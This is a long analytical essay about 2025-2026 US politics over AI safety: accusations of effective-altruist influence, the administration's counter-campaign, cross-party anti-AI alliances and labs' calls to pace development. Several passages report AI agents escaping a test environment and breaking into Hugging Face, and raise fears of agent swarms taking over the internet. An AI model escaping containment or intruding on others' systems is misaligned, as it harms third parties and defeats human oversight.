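In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, committees and federal agencies through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon recruits and trains people with technology expertise, then introduces them to offices that might take them. The office chooses and supervises the fellow but doesn't pay the salary. Congress has few technical staff, so offices find it hard to turn down a free expert. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to the risk of human extinction and away from problems such as biased algorithms. Horizon denied promoting any policy agenda.

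That December Politico reported that RAND, a research institute with large grants from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article about the same network, quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher who thought officials had come to believe in existential risk because they kept hearing about it. The researcher said Washington had "skipped entirely" the research into whether the risk exists. The researcher wanted to stay anonymous for fear of losing funding. This suggests that dependence on donors can discourage dissent, though it doesn't show that any donor would have punished it.

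Donors have also funded journalists. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian and pays their salaries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The center's funders include Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a decade of such grants has created a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

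It is fair to call this a pipeline, but the donors hardly hid it. Open Philanthropy published its grants, and the offices knew who was paying. Politico reported, also in December 2023, that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association. Anyone who suspects Horizon's fellows of serving their funder should suspect the companies' fellows too.

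Researchers could study whether fellows change policy by comparing how an office's support for AI bills changed after a fellow arrived with how it changed over the same period in similar offices that never had one. Simply comparing offices with and without fellows would exaggerate the effect, because offices already worried about AI are more likely to ask for a fellow.

### "Regulatory capture" and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

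In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the accusation against Anthropic. Jack Clark of Anthropic had published an essay about being both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. Sacks replied that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that was hurting start-ups. A week later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

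Sacks had a point about Anthropic's influence, since SB 53 closely resembled what the company had asked for and placed little burden on it. But regulatory capture normally protects a large firm from smaller ones, and SB 53 did that badly because it exempted them. Anthropic also could not have been behind most of the AI bills in state legislatures that year, many of which dealt with deepfakes, hiring or chatbots for children.

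The next month Sacks offered a different explanation, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion to manufacture distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping the nonprofits that warn about AI and the donors who fund them. One of the billionaires was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose donations had stopped three years earlier.

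According to Fortune, Sacks cited polling as evidence that what he called "propaganda money" had worked. In that polling, 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Those figures match Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which also gives 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. Neither country was the target of a billion-dollar campaign, so something else probably explains most of the difference between rich Western countries and China.

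The Logic, a Canadian business publication, has also described a "coordinated and well-funded global effort", citing as an example Open Philanthropy's significant donations to both the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy did fund both, but Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute left it with little need for Open Philanthropy's money.

Sacks's two accusations are hard to reconcile. The charge of regulatory capture implies that Anthropic exaggerates its fears to make money, while the charge that a movement of believers directs the company implies that its fears are sincere and that it might accept losses to act on them. A rule that would cost Anthropic a lot of money could distinguish between them, because only a sincere believer would support it. Sacks repeated the first accusation in November 2026, when he called Amodei's proposals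 for new federal legislation "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk was secretly behind some of its critics. While defending itself against his lawsuit in 2025, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, several of which had criticised its plan to restructure, and asked some of them whether Musk was funding them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner with a demand for documents, including private messages about SB 53.

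OpenAI had some reason to ask, since Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. OpenAI's interest in a California bill was much harder to justify. Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises, both said they had taken no money from Musk. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

A subpoena is one of the few tools that can show whether someone is secretly directing a group, because it forces people to hand over private messages. No evidence has emerged that Musk directed either group. Even a critic with nothing to hide may speak out less after paying a lawyer to answer a subpoena.

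### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By early 2026 Anthropic was supplying its model Claude to the US military, and the Pentagon wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human control. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate it a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Hegseth, quoted by Nolan and Forlini, accused Anthropic of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related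 order.

Effective altruism explains little about this dispute. Civil-liberties groups have opposed mass surveillance for decades. OpenAI, which signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, said it had the same two concerns. Anthropic also acted publicly and in its own name. But Hegseth's statement showed other officials that they could attach the label to a company that disagreed with them about something other than extinction.

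### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

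Several colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, though he thought the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

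Some people suspected a publicity stunt before Anthropic's share sale. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon replied that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation, because he had left two months before any of his shares vested. That is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though someone may still have helped him plan it.

The post had more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Politicians also reacted faster. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the attempt to block state AI laws, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty.

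### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Accelerationists began responding that week. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) recounts that All-In, a podcast Sacks hosts with three other technology investors, spent much of its next episode on the idea that "doomers" had orchestrated the reaction to Coxon. Over the following weekend, Amodei, Sam Altman and other company leaders backed slower development, which made them new targets in the dispute.

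On Monday 14 September, Trump telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during Huang's on-stage interview at the All-In Summit. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told him, calling the whole idea a hoax, and the audience cheered. At about the same time, a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

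Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon was due to appear the next day with Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. Bannon's inclusion is hard to reconcile with an account of left-wing effective altruists opposing Trump.

The officials' posts were part of an organised effort. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an administration casting effective altruists as the enemy. The attacks then spread to groups that test AI models. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026) likened these groups to the researchers who had pressed social media companies to remove false claims, and called them "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". Its case against METR, one such group, includes the chief executive's support for open borders and METR's collaboration with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government.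 Opinions on immigration have no bearing on whether an AI model can hack a computer, and federal funding is an odd objection in a campaign led by federal officials.

### Amodei as the target

In the week of 21 September, a memo that placed Amodei at the foundation of effective altruism began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Scoop* that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House had written it. The adviser argued that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". A section headed "The Anthropic knot" covered Amodei's sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy. The memo also mentioned abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying them directly to Amodei.

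Amodei can accurately be called an early supporter of effective altruism, though not a founder, because he took the Giving What We Can pledge early and has old ties to the movement. He has told interviewers that he isn't a member, which is true in the sense that the movement has no membership, but his history is more informative.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis had also called for slower development, but Trump's allies singled out Amodei. Curi and Caputo's sources said his politics made him an easy foil. Months earlier, when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting with Trump, officials had advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". The memo reached the White House as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a hostile government could make investors nervous.

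### The case for coordination

On 29 October, the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed attempt to prove a plot. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Wang connects three events: a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" a week later, and Coxon's resignation. The argument relies on links between people and organisations, and in a sample of those links, some hold up better than others.

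| The Review's link | Check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, took donations "from Anthropic" | Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates; such totals combine gifts from a company's employees and its employee-funded committee | People at Anthropic support both men |
| Obernolte's bill followed the incident | He had published an earlier draft on 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure | He wanted a federal law already |
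| Page Hedley, who leads Guidelight AI Standards, was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which took $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund | FTX collapsed in 2022, and Hedley was at Longview in 2024 and 2025 | Hedley has long-standing ties to effective altruism, including a talk at one of its conferences in 2016 |
| Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, worked at an institute founded by "fellow effective altruist" Jason Crawford | Crawford is a leading writer in progress studies, which examines how to speed up technological and economic progress, and has debated effective altruists as an outsider | No tie to effective altruism |
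| Adler gave to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group "primarily funded by Anthropic" | Anthropic gave that group $40 million of at least $100 million by July, and barred its use in elections | Adler and Anthropic support the same network |
| Guidelight and Encode helped to organise the letter | The letter itself named both | Open coordination |

The mistake about Crawford matters because he is much closer to techno-optimism than to the safety movement. If working for him makes someone an effective altruist, the label covers nearly everyone who writes about technology and the future. Adler also spent about four years at OpenAI, which is a more obvious source of his worries.

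Hedley's history is a real connection, and an article about the letter could reasonably mention it, but it doesn't show that he told any of the more than 1,000 signatories what to think. Supporting the claim "premeditated" would require evidence from before 21 July, such as a plan to use the next accident to demand a slowdown. Campaigners of every kind respond to accidents, and effective altruists didn't arrange for OpenAI's agents to escape. Lieu and Obernolte had co-led the House's AI task force in 2024, so a quick response from them needs no special explanation.

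Peter Thiel co-founded the Review in 1987, and Sacks once edited it. A reader who applied the article's method to the Review could conclude that Sacks was behind the investigation, and that would be equally unfair to the students who wrote it.

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues more narrowly that Coxon was not an ordinary programmer who became frightened by his own work. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics through technology, which had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received $20,159 from a Good Ventures scholarship programme, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits. Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip". He adds that 80,000 Hours has long advised people to take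 jobs at AI companies and change them from within, and that Coxon told TIME he hoped to go into public communication about AI.

If these details are right, Coxon was probably worried about AI before he joined OpenAI, and some reporters oversimplified his story. But his post was about what people at the companies believed, and a colleague with no scholarship could have checked it just as easily. Hubinger, Marks and Benton did so within days. A scholarship four years earlier also does little to explain why he gave up shares that might have been worth far more. Goertzel himself finds Coxon's fears "heartfelt" and thinks only that the timing was "probably" no coincidence.

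Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* makes clear that Goertzel, an AI entrepreneur, wants AGI built faster and in a decentralised way. He used to be research director of Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, so past membership of a circle evidently doesn't determine what a person thinks now.

The size of Coxon's audience is also poor evidence of a plot. Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, argues that no fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because otherwise the AI industry would have bought itself a better image. This goes slightly too far, since a network of friends might help a post start to spread. But Leike had at least as many friends in AI safety as Coxon, and his post got about a sixteenth as many views. Lichtenberg has a more complete explanation. By September most Americans opposed new data centres nearby, and he thinks this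 backlash had made them more willing to listen to a warning about AI. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim, true or false, seems more believable each time people hear it.

### The same test for the other side

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) turned the accusation on the people making it. The analysis appeared in Model Republic, which is published by the Midas Project, an organisation Tyler Johnston founded. OpenAI had subpoenaed him the year before. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had existed for some time, and the use of each rose sharply after Coxon's resignation.

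Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with a stake in the outcome, including Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast, the White House and Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for Trump's AI policies. Johnston concludes that the charge of a concerted campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

That is roughly right, but his evidence has the same weakness. He searched for accounts promoting the attacks, so he was bound to find that they promoted them. A sharp rise after 8 September could come from a shared plan or from many people reacting to the same post, and daily tweet counts can't show which. Johnston also found critics with no known link to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss extinction as hype. Better evidence of a shared plan would be accounts using the same unusual phrase within minutes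 of one another, before it had appeared anywhere else in public.

Philip Dowdell came closer to finding secret direction. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on 16 November, he traced links that more than 80 influencers had posted on X. The links sent readers almost instantly through a tracking address with a code identifying the influencer and the campaign. Dowdell connected the address to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks or sign-ups. He found at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Most attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the administration's policy on China and chips, while three of the promoted articles favoured more caution about AI. Most of the posts didn't mention payment.

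One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, the nonprofit linked to Leading the Future. Several other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action. The client behind most of the campaigns is unknown, and Urban Legend declined to comment. The tracking codes make undisclosed payment likely, which is more than either the Review or Goertzel found. They don't show that payment caused the September backlash, since the campaigns had been running for more than a year and covered many other subjects.

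Schachtel also publishes The Dossier, a newsletter that accused the other side of paying for false grassroots support. Its article *Astroturf and EA Dollars* covers Humans First, a group that recruited a correspondent from Bannon's show as a co-founder and got Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck to sign its founding document. The article traces the group's incorporation to Oliver Zhang, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, and Arunim Agarwal. If Humans First let conservatives believe that it had arisen without help from the safety movement, those conservatives have a fair complaint. But Bannon's show had been attacking AI and transhumanism for years, so its correspondent had little need for effective altruists to supply the opinion.

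| Evidence | Shared funding | Shared belief | Open coordination | Concealed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico on fellows, 2023 | Yes | Partly | Yes, in placing fellows | No |
| Stanford Review | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the letter | No |
| Goertzel on Coxon | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| White House memo | No | Yes | No | Private plan, but no proof that anyone followed it |
| Johnston's tweets | For some accounts | Yes | Yes, among official accounts | No |
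| Dowdell's tracked links | Likely payments | Unclear | In one disclosed advertisement | Likely, with most clients unknown |

The memo can't have started the officials' campaign, because it began circulating about a week after the Pentagon's post. It shows that a political adviser was privately writing lines of attack for people in the White House to use, which is normal in politics. Effective altruists presumably exchange drafts and advice in private too. A critic who treats the memo as sinister and a safety group's planning document as innocent, or the reverse, would need to point to a lie or a hidden payment.

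Accelerationists had better-documented influence over federal AI policy in 2026 than effective altruists did. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House so much that it considered reviewing powerful models for 90 days before release. Basu reports that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was far too long. By September, Sacks was co-chairing the president's science council, whose members included Marc Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and David Friedberg, who hosts the All-In podcast with Sacks. These ties were public, and a White House spokesman defended open communication with technology leaders as a reason for America's lead.

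### Peter Singer's reply and critics on the left

Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on the drowning child helped to inspire effective altruism, answered the Pentagon on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He contrasts the lives the movement's charities have saved with the deaths researchers attribute to Trump's foreign aid cuts. He says that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted, and that the recent break-ins by AI agents have proved them right. He also says that he isn't an "AI doomer" and believes AI can go well.

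Singer cites polling reported by The Economist in which a majority of people familiar with effective altruism's ideas supported it, and compares this with Trump's approval rating of minus 26. The comparison is unfair to Trump because nearly every American has an opinion of the president, while the people who know what effective altruism stands for are a small and probably sympathetic group. His point about the agents is better, but a break-in shows only that AI can disobey its makers, not that it might kill everyone.

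None of this answers the accusation of hidden influence. Singer writes that effective altruists "inspired" leaders at AI companies to call for slower development, which Sacks could quote in support of the accusation. A more direct reply would be that the influence was mostly visible, in published grants, signed letters and forum posts that critics can read. Daniela Amodei's claim to know little about effective altruism made that reply harder to give, because playing down real connections encourages critics to look for more.

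Trump's officials treated effective altruists as enemies of the technology industry in the White House memo, while writers on the left objected that they were too close to it. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the left-wing New Republic, describes the administration as hostile to both effectiveness and altruism, but argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the philosophy because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Both sides can point to Anthropic, whose leaders warn about AI and have become very rich by building it.

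Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement of recruiting people to help the global poor and then steering them towards AI. Many early members did switch to AI, but they debated the change at length on a public forum, and much of the movement's money still goes to global health. The German group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that superintelligence gets too much attention when existing systems already need rules. Both criticisms could be right even if nobody is giving secret orders.

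Organisations that needed no encouragement from effective altruists also responded to Coxon's warning. Public Citizen, a consumer group that has criticised large corporations since the 1970s, used it to criticise the AI companies in *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for American public radio, describes a range of competing voices rather than two sides. These voices would presumably agree more often if one movement were directing them all.

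### Did the campaign change opinion?

Officials attacked effective altruism in the same weeks that Coxon's warning was spreading, so their effects are hard to separate in national polls. Johnston cites a finding by the polling firm Blue Rose Research that AI rose more in importance to the public in one week of September than in the whole previous year. Nolan and Forlini suggest that anti-AI feeling grew after the administration's campaign began. They cite the Politico poll on the risk that AI will destroy humanity, but give no earlier result from the same question, so a reader can't tell whether concern rose. Singer cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the speed of AI development, a view people can hold without having heard of effective altruism.

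The November election gives indirect evidence. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and that the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The campaign clearly didn't make the subject go away. But the pollsters asked about AI and data centres together, so the result doesn't distinguish voters worried about extinction from those worried about electricity bills.

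A campaign like this could also succeed without changing overall public opinion. Basu reports a fear inside AI companies that warnings about catastrophe will come to seem anti-Trump. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and 60% of each want compulsory safety tests. If the attacks reduce Republican support to 50% and Democratic support rises to 70% in reaction, combined support stays at 60%, but a bill that both parties might have passed becomes much harder to pass.

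Pollsters could measure this fairly cheaply by showing the Pentagon's post to a random half of a large sample and an unrelated post to the other half. They would then ask everyone about safety testing and compare the two halves' answers within each party. They could also ask who had already heard of effective altruism.

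## Alliances that cross the old lines

Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, agree about very little, but both signed a statement against superintelligence in October 2025 and a longer "pro-human" declaration in March 2026. In Virginia, Republicans and Democrats have campaigned together against data centres. By September 2026, the heads of rival AI companies were calling for slower development.

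People can support the same demand for different reasons as long as each gets something they want from it. Their alliance comes under strain when one partner can get what it wants without the others, or when someone has to turn the demand into a detailed law.

### Left, right and the churches

A broad alliance opposed the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. The opponents included Senator Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and Bannon, according to *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, an article by Woolf in Transformer. (Transformer's publisher takes money from the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving.) Senator Josh Hawley was one of the first Republicans to attack the plan. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors also objected, while praising Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

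Their reasons had little in common. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator and former school counsellor, wanted to save a child protection law her state had just passed. The governors were defending their own powers. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's show, told Woolf that building a mind greater than the human one was among "the most blasphemous endeavors" possible. A group of Christian ministers who had written to the White House that May wanted AI to advance responsibly, not slowly. These differences did not matter in the Senate, because opponents of the ban only had to agree that states should keep their powers, not on how to use them.

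Critics of AI's present-day harms also joined such alliances, though many had long distrusted effective altruists. The AI Now Institute, a research group in this camp, describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". The investor Roger McNamee told Woolf that a program applying statistics to stored data couldn't threaten humanity's existence, and that companies talked about extinction to make their products seem revolutionary. People who believe this can still want those companies regulated.

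### Two joint statements

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised both statements that Bannon and Rice signed. It released the first on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) and later counted almost 65,000 signatures. The second came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, which Nguyen describes in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), based on interviews with people involved. About 90 people attended, and they didn't know who else was coming until they walked in.

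| | Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Pro-human declaration, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One sentence | 33 principles |
| Superintelligence | Prohibited until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | The same, in almost the same words |
| Other demands | None | Safety tests for chatbots, no AI monopolies, no legal personhood for AI, criminal penalties for some executives |
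| Scientists | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Bengio, Russell |
| Political figures | Bannon, Glenn Beck, Rice | Bannon, Beck, Rice, Ralph Nader |
| Religious signatories | Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti | Moore, Kim, the Congress of Christian Leaders |
| Unions and labour groups | None among those FLI highlighted | American Federation of Teachers, AFL-CIO Tech Institute |
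| AI companies | Some researchers and a few executives | Not invited to the meeting |

The October statement was short enough for people to sign without agreeing on anything else, including how to measure "strong public buy-in". FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Moore, an evangelical leader, who wanted companies to "rapidly develop" AI tools that cure diseases. Russell, a computer scientist, said the proposal only required adequate safety measures and wasn't a ban in the usual sense.

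FLI's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure came from a poll in which 5% supported the current, unregulated development of AI. The other 95% included people who wanted only modest rules and perhaps some with no opinion. In the same poll, a smaller but still clear majority, 64%, thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable.

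FLI kept the industry out of the New Orleans meeting. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that corporate interests ended up dominating every such event she attended. FLI had included the industry in its 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the resulting principles for AI research.

Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union could put only so much pressure on legislators over child safety by itself, but that they would worry more if churches, other unions and some of its usual opponents made the same demand. FLI gained in return, because groups that had joined to protect children or jobs also endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence.

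The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) never mentions extinction. It lists risks to jobs, privacy, democracy and childhood, and condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. That wording suits Christians who object to transhumanism as well as left-wing critics of Silicon Valley. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, could therefore sign without adopting the safety community's main argument. Effective altruists who take the welfare of digital minds seriously would have more trouble signing, because the signatories want to rule out legal personhood for AI.

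The signatories agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a signature doesn't show that someone would support all 33 in a bill. FLI's polling has a similar weakness. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 83% of voters agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. But respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026), and few people would choose a future in which humanity loses control. Asking what they would give up to prevent that future would have been a harder test of their support.

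### Where the alliances broke

Humans First, a campaign group that grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, tried to unite left and right. In March 2026 it held a public meeting in a New York church. Allen spoke for Trump's supporters, and the organisers included Jeremy Ornstein, who was known for his work in the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that the audience included AI engineers and neighbours worried about their electricity bills. The organisers said they were nonpartisan, but Spitfire News noted that Trump supporters appeared throughout the group's social media.

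Humans First's experiment with left-wing partners lasted a month. In April, the group relaunched as "grassroots conservatives" with an "America First" AI policy, under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. She told the Washington Examiner that left and right had different vocabularies and ways of working (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). Some conservatives suspected that effective altruists were behind the group, which gave it another reason to drop its left-wing partners, though Kremer didn't mention this. She said the group had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz.

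The group didn't soften its demands. In May, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. This demand goes further than California's SB 53, which only requires disclosure. Left and right may therefore do better to make similar demands separately, each to its own politicians, than to work together.

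On the left, the main disagreement is over priorities. Sanders, who met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in February 2026, spoke at length about extinction when he announced his bill for a moratorium on data centres. His co-sponsor, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, did not, and according to Transformer she used "existential" to describe deepfakes, immigration enforcement and electricity costs. Under the bill, construction could resume once Congress had passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and prevent higher electricity prices. The bill doesn't define "safe", so a later Congress could satisfy the unions and environmental groups, which have far more members than the safety groups, while doing little about superintelligence.

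Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir has also accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development". This distrust grew when Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, spent money supporting Valerie Foushee against the progressive Nida Allam in a North Carolina primary. One writer on AI politics, commenting on Transformer's article, predicted that this would make progressives "skeptical of Anthropic forever", although Anthropic's gifts were not for elections. Safety donors who buy advertisements for a candidate may lose the trust of activists whose help they need later.

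### The votes on data centres

Local opposition to data centres has been more successful than any joint statement. In November 2026 the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, Gage reported. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that anger about them also helped Democrats win several important races.

This opposition owes little to effective altruism. Chow and Booth described a gathering in Virginia of nearly 200 activists, both Republicans and Democrats, who feared environmental and social damage and blamed corporate greed. FLI did plan to spend up to $8 million on advertisements about AI in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, which may have added to the unease. But people notice a large building project nearby or a higher electricity bill without being shown advertisements. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports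 that by July the idea of a national moratorium on data centres was becoming mainstream among House Democrats.

Safety groups can welcome local votes against data centres because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. But one county's refusal does little to limit total computing power, because the developer can build in another. Neighbours may also drop their objections if they get cheaper electricity or a quieter cooling system, neither of which would reassure someone who fears superintelligence. Only a national or international limit would slow AI much, and that would require voters to care about data centres far from their homes.

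### The companies ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026 employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August.

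The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needed them. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don’t want a pause". Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI endorsed the signatories' proposal as a company.

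They turned to the government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a company values a year in which everyone slows down at 3, a year in which everyone races at 2, racing alone at 4 and slowing down alone at 1. Each company gains 1 by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. Now suppose inspectors would expose a cheat after three months and the rival would then start racing too. The cheat would get 4 for a quarter of the year and 2 for the rest, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement. With these numbers, complying is better than cheating if inspectors would catch a cheat in less than six months.

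Amodei built his plan around such inspectors. He had opposed the 2023 call for a pause, and in 2025 he supported laws that only required transparency. In June 2026 he called for binding rules like those for aircraft. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the rate at which AI models become more capable. He wrote that progress had become much faster since the summer because AI was getting better at building its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have helped little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

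He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and immediately committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Their governments would help, because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with countries such as China.

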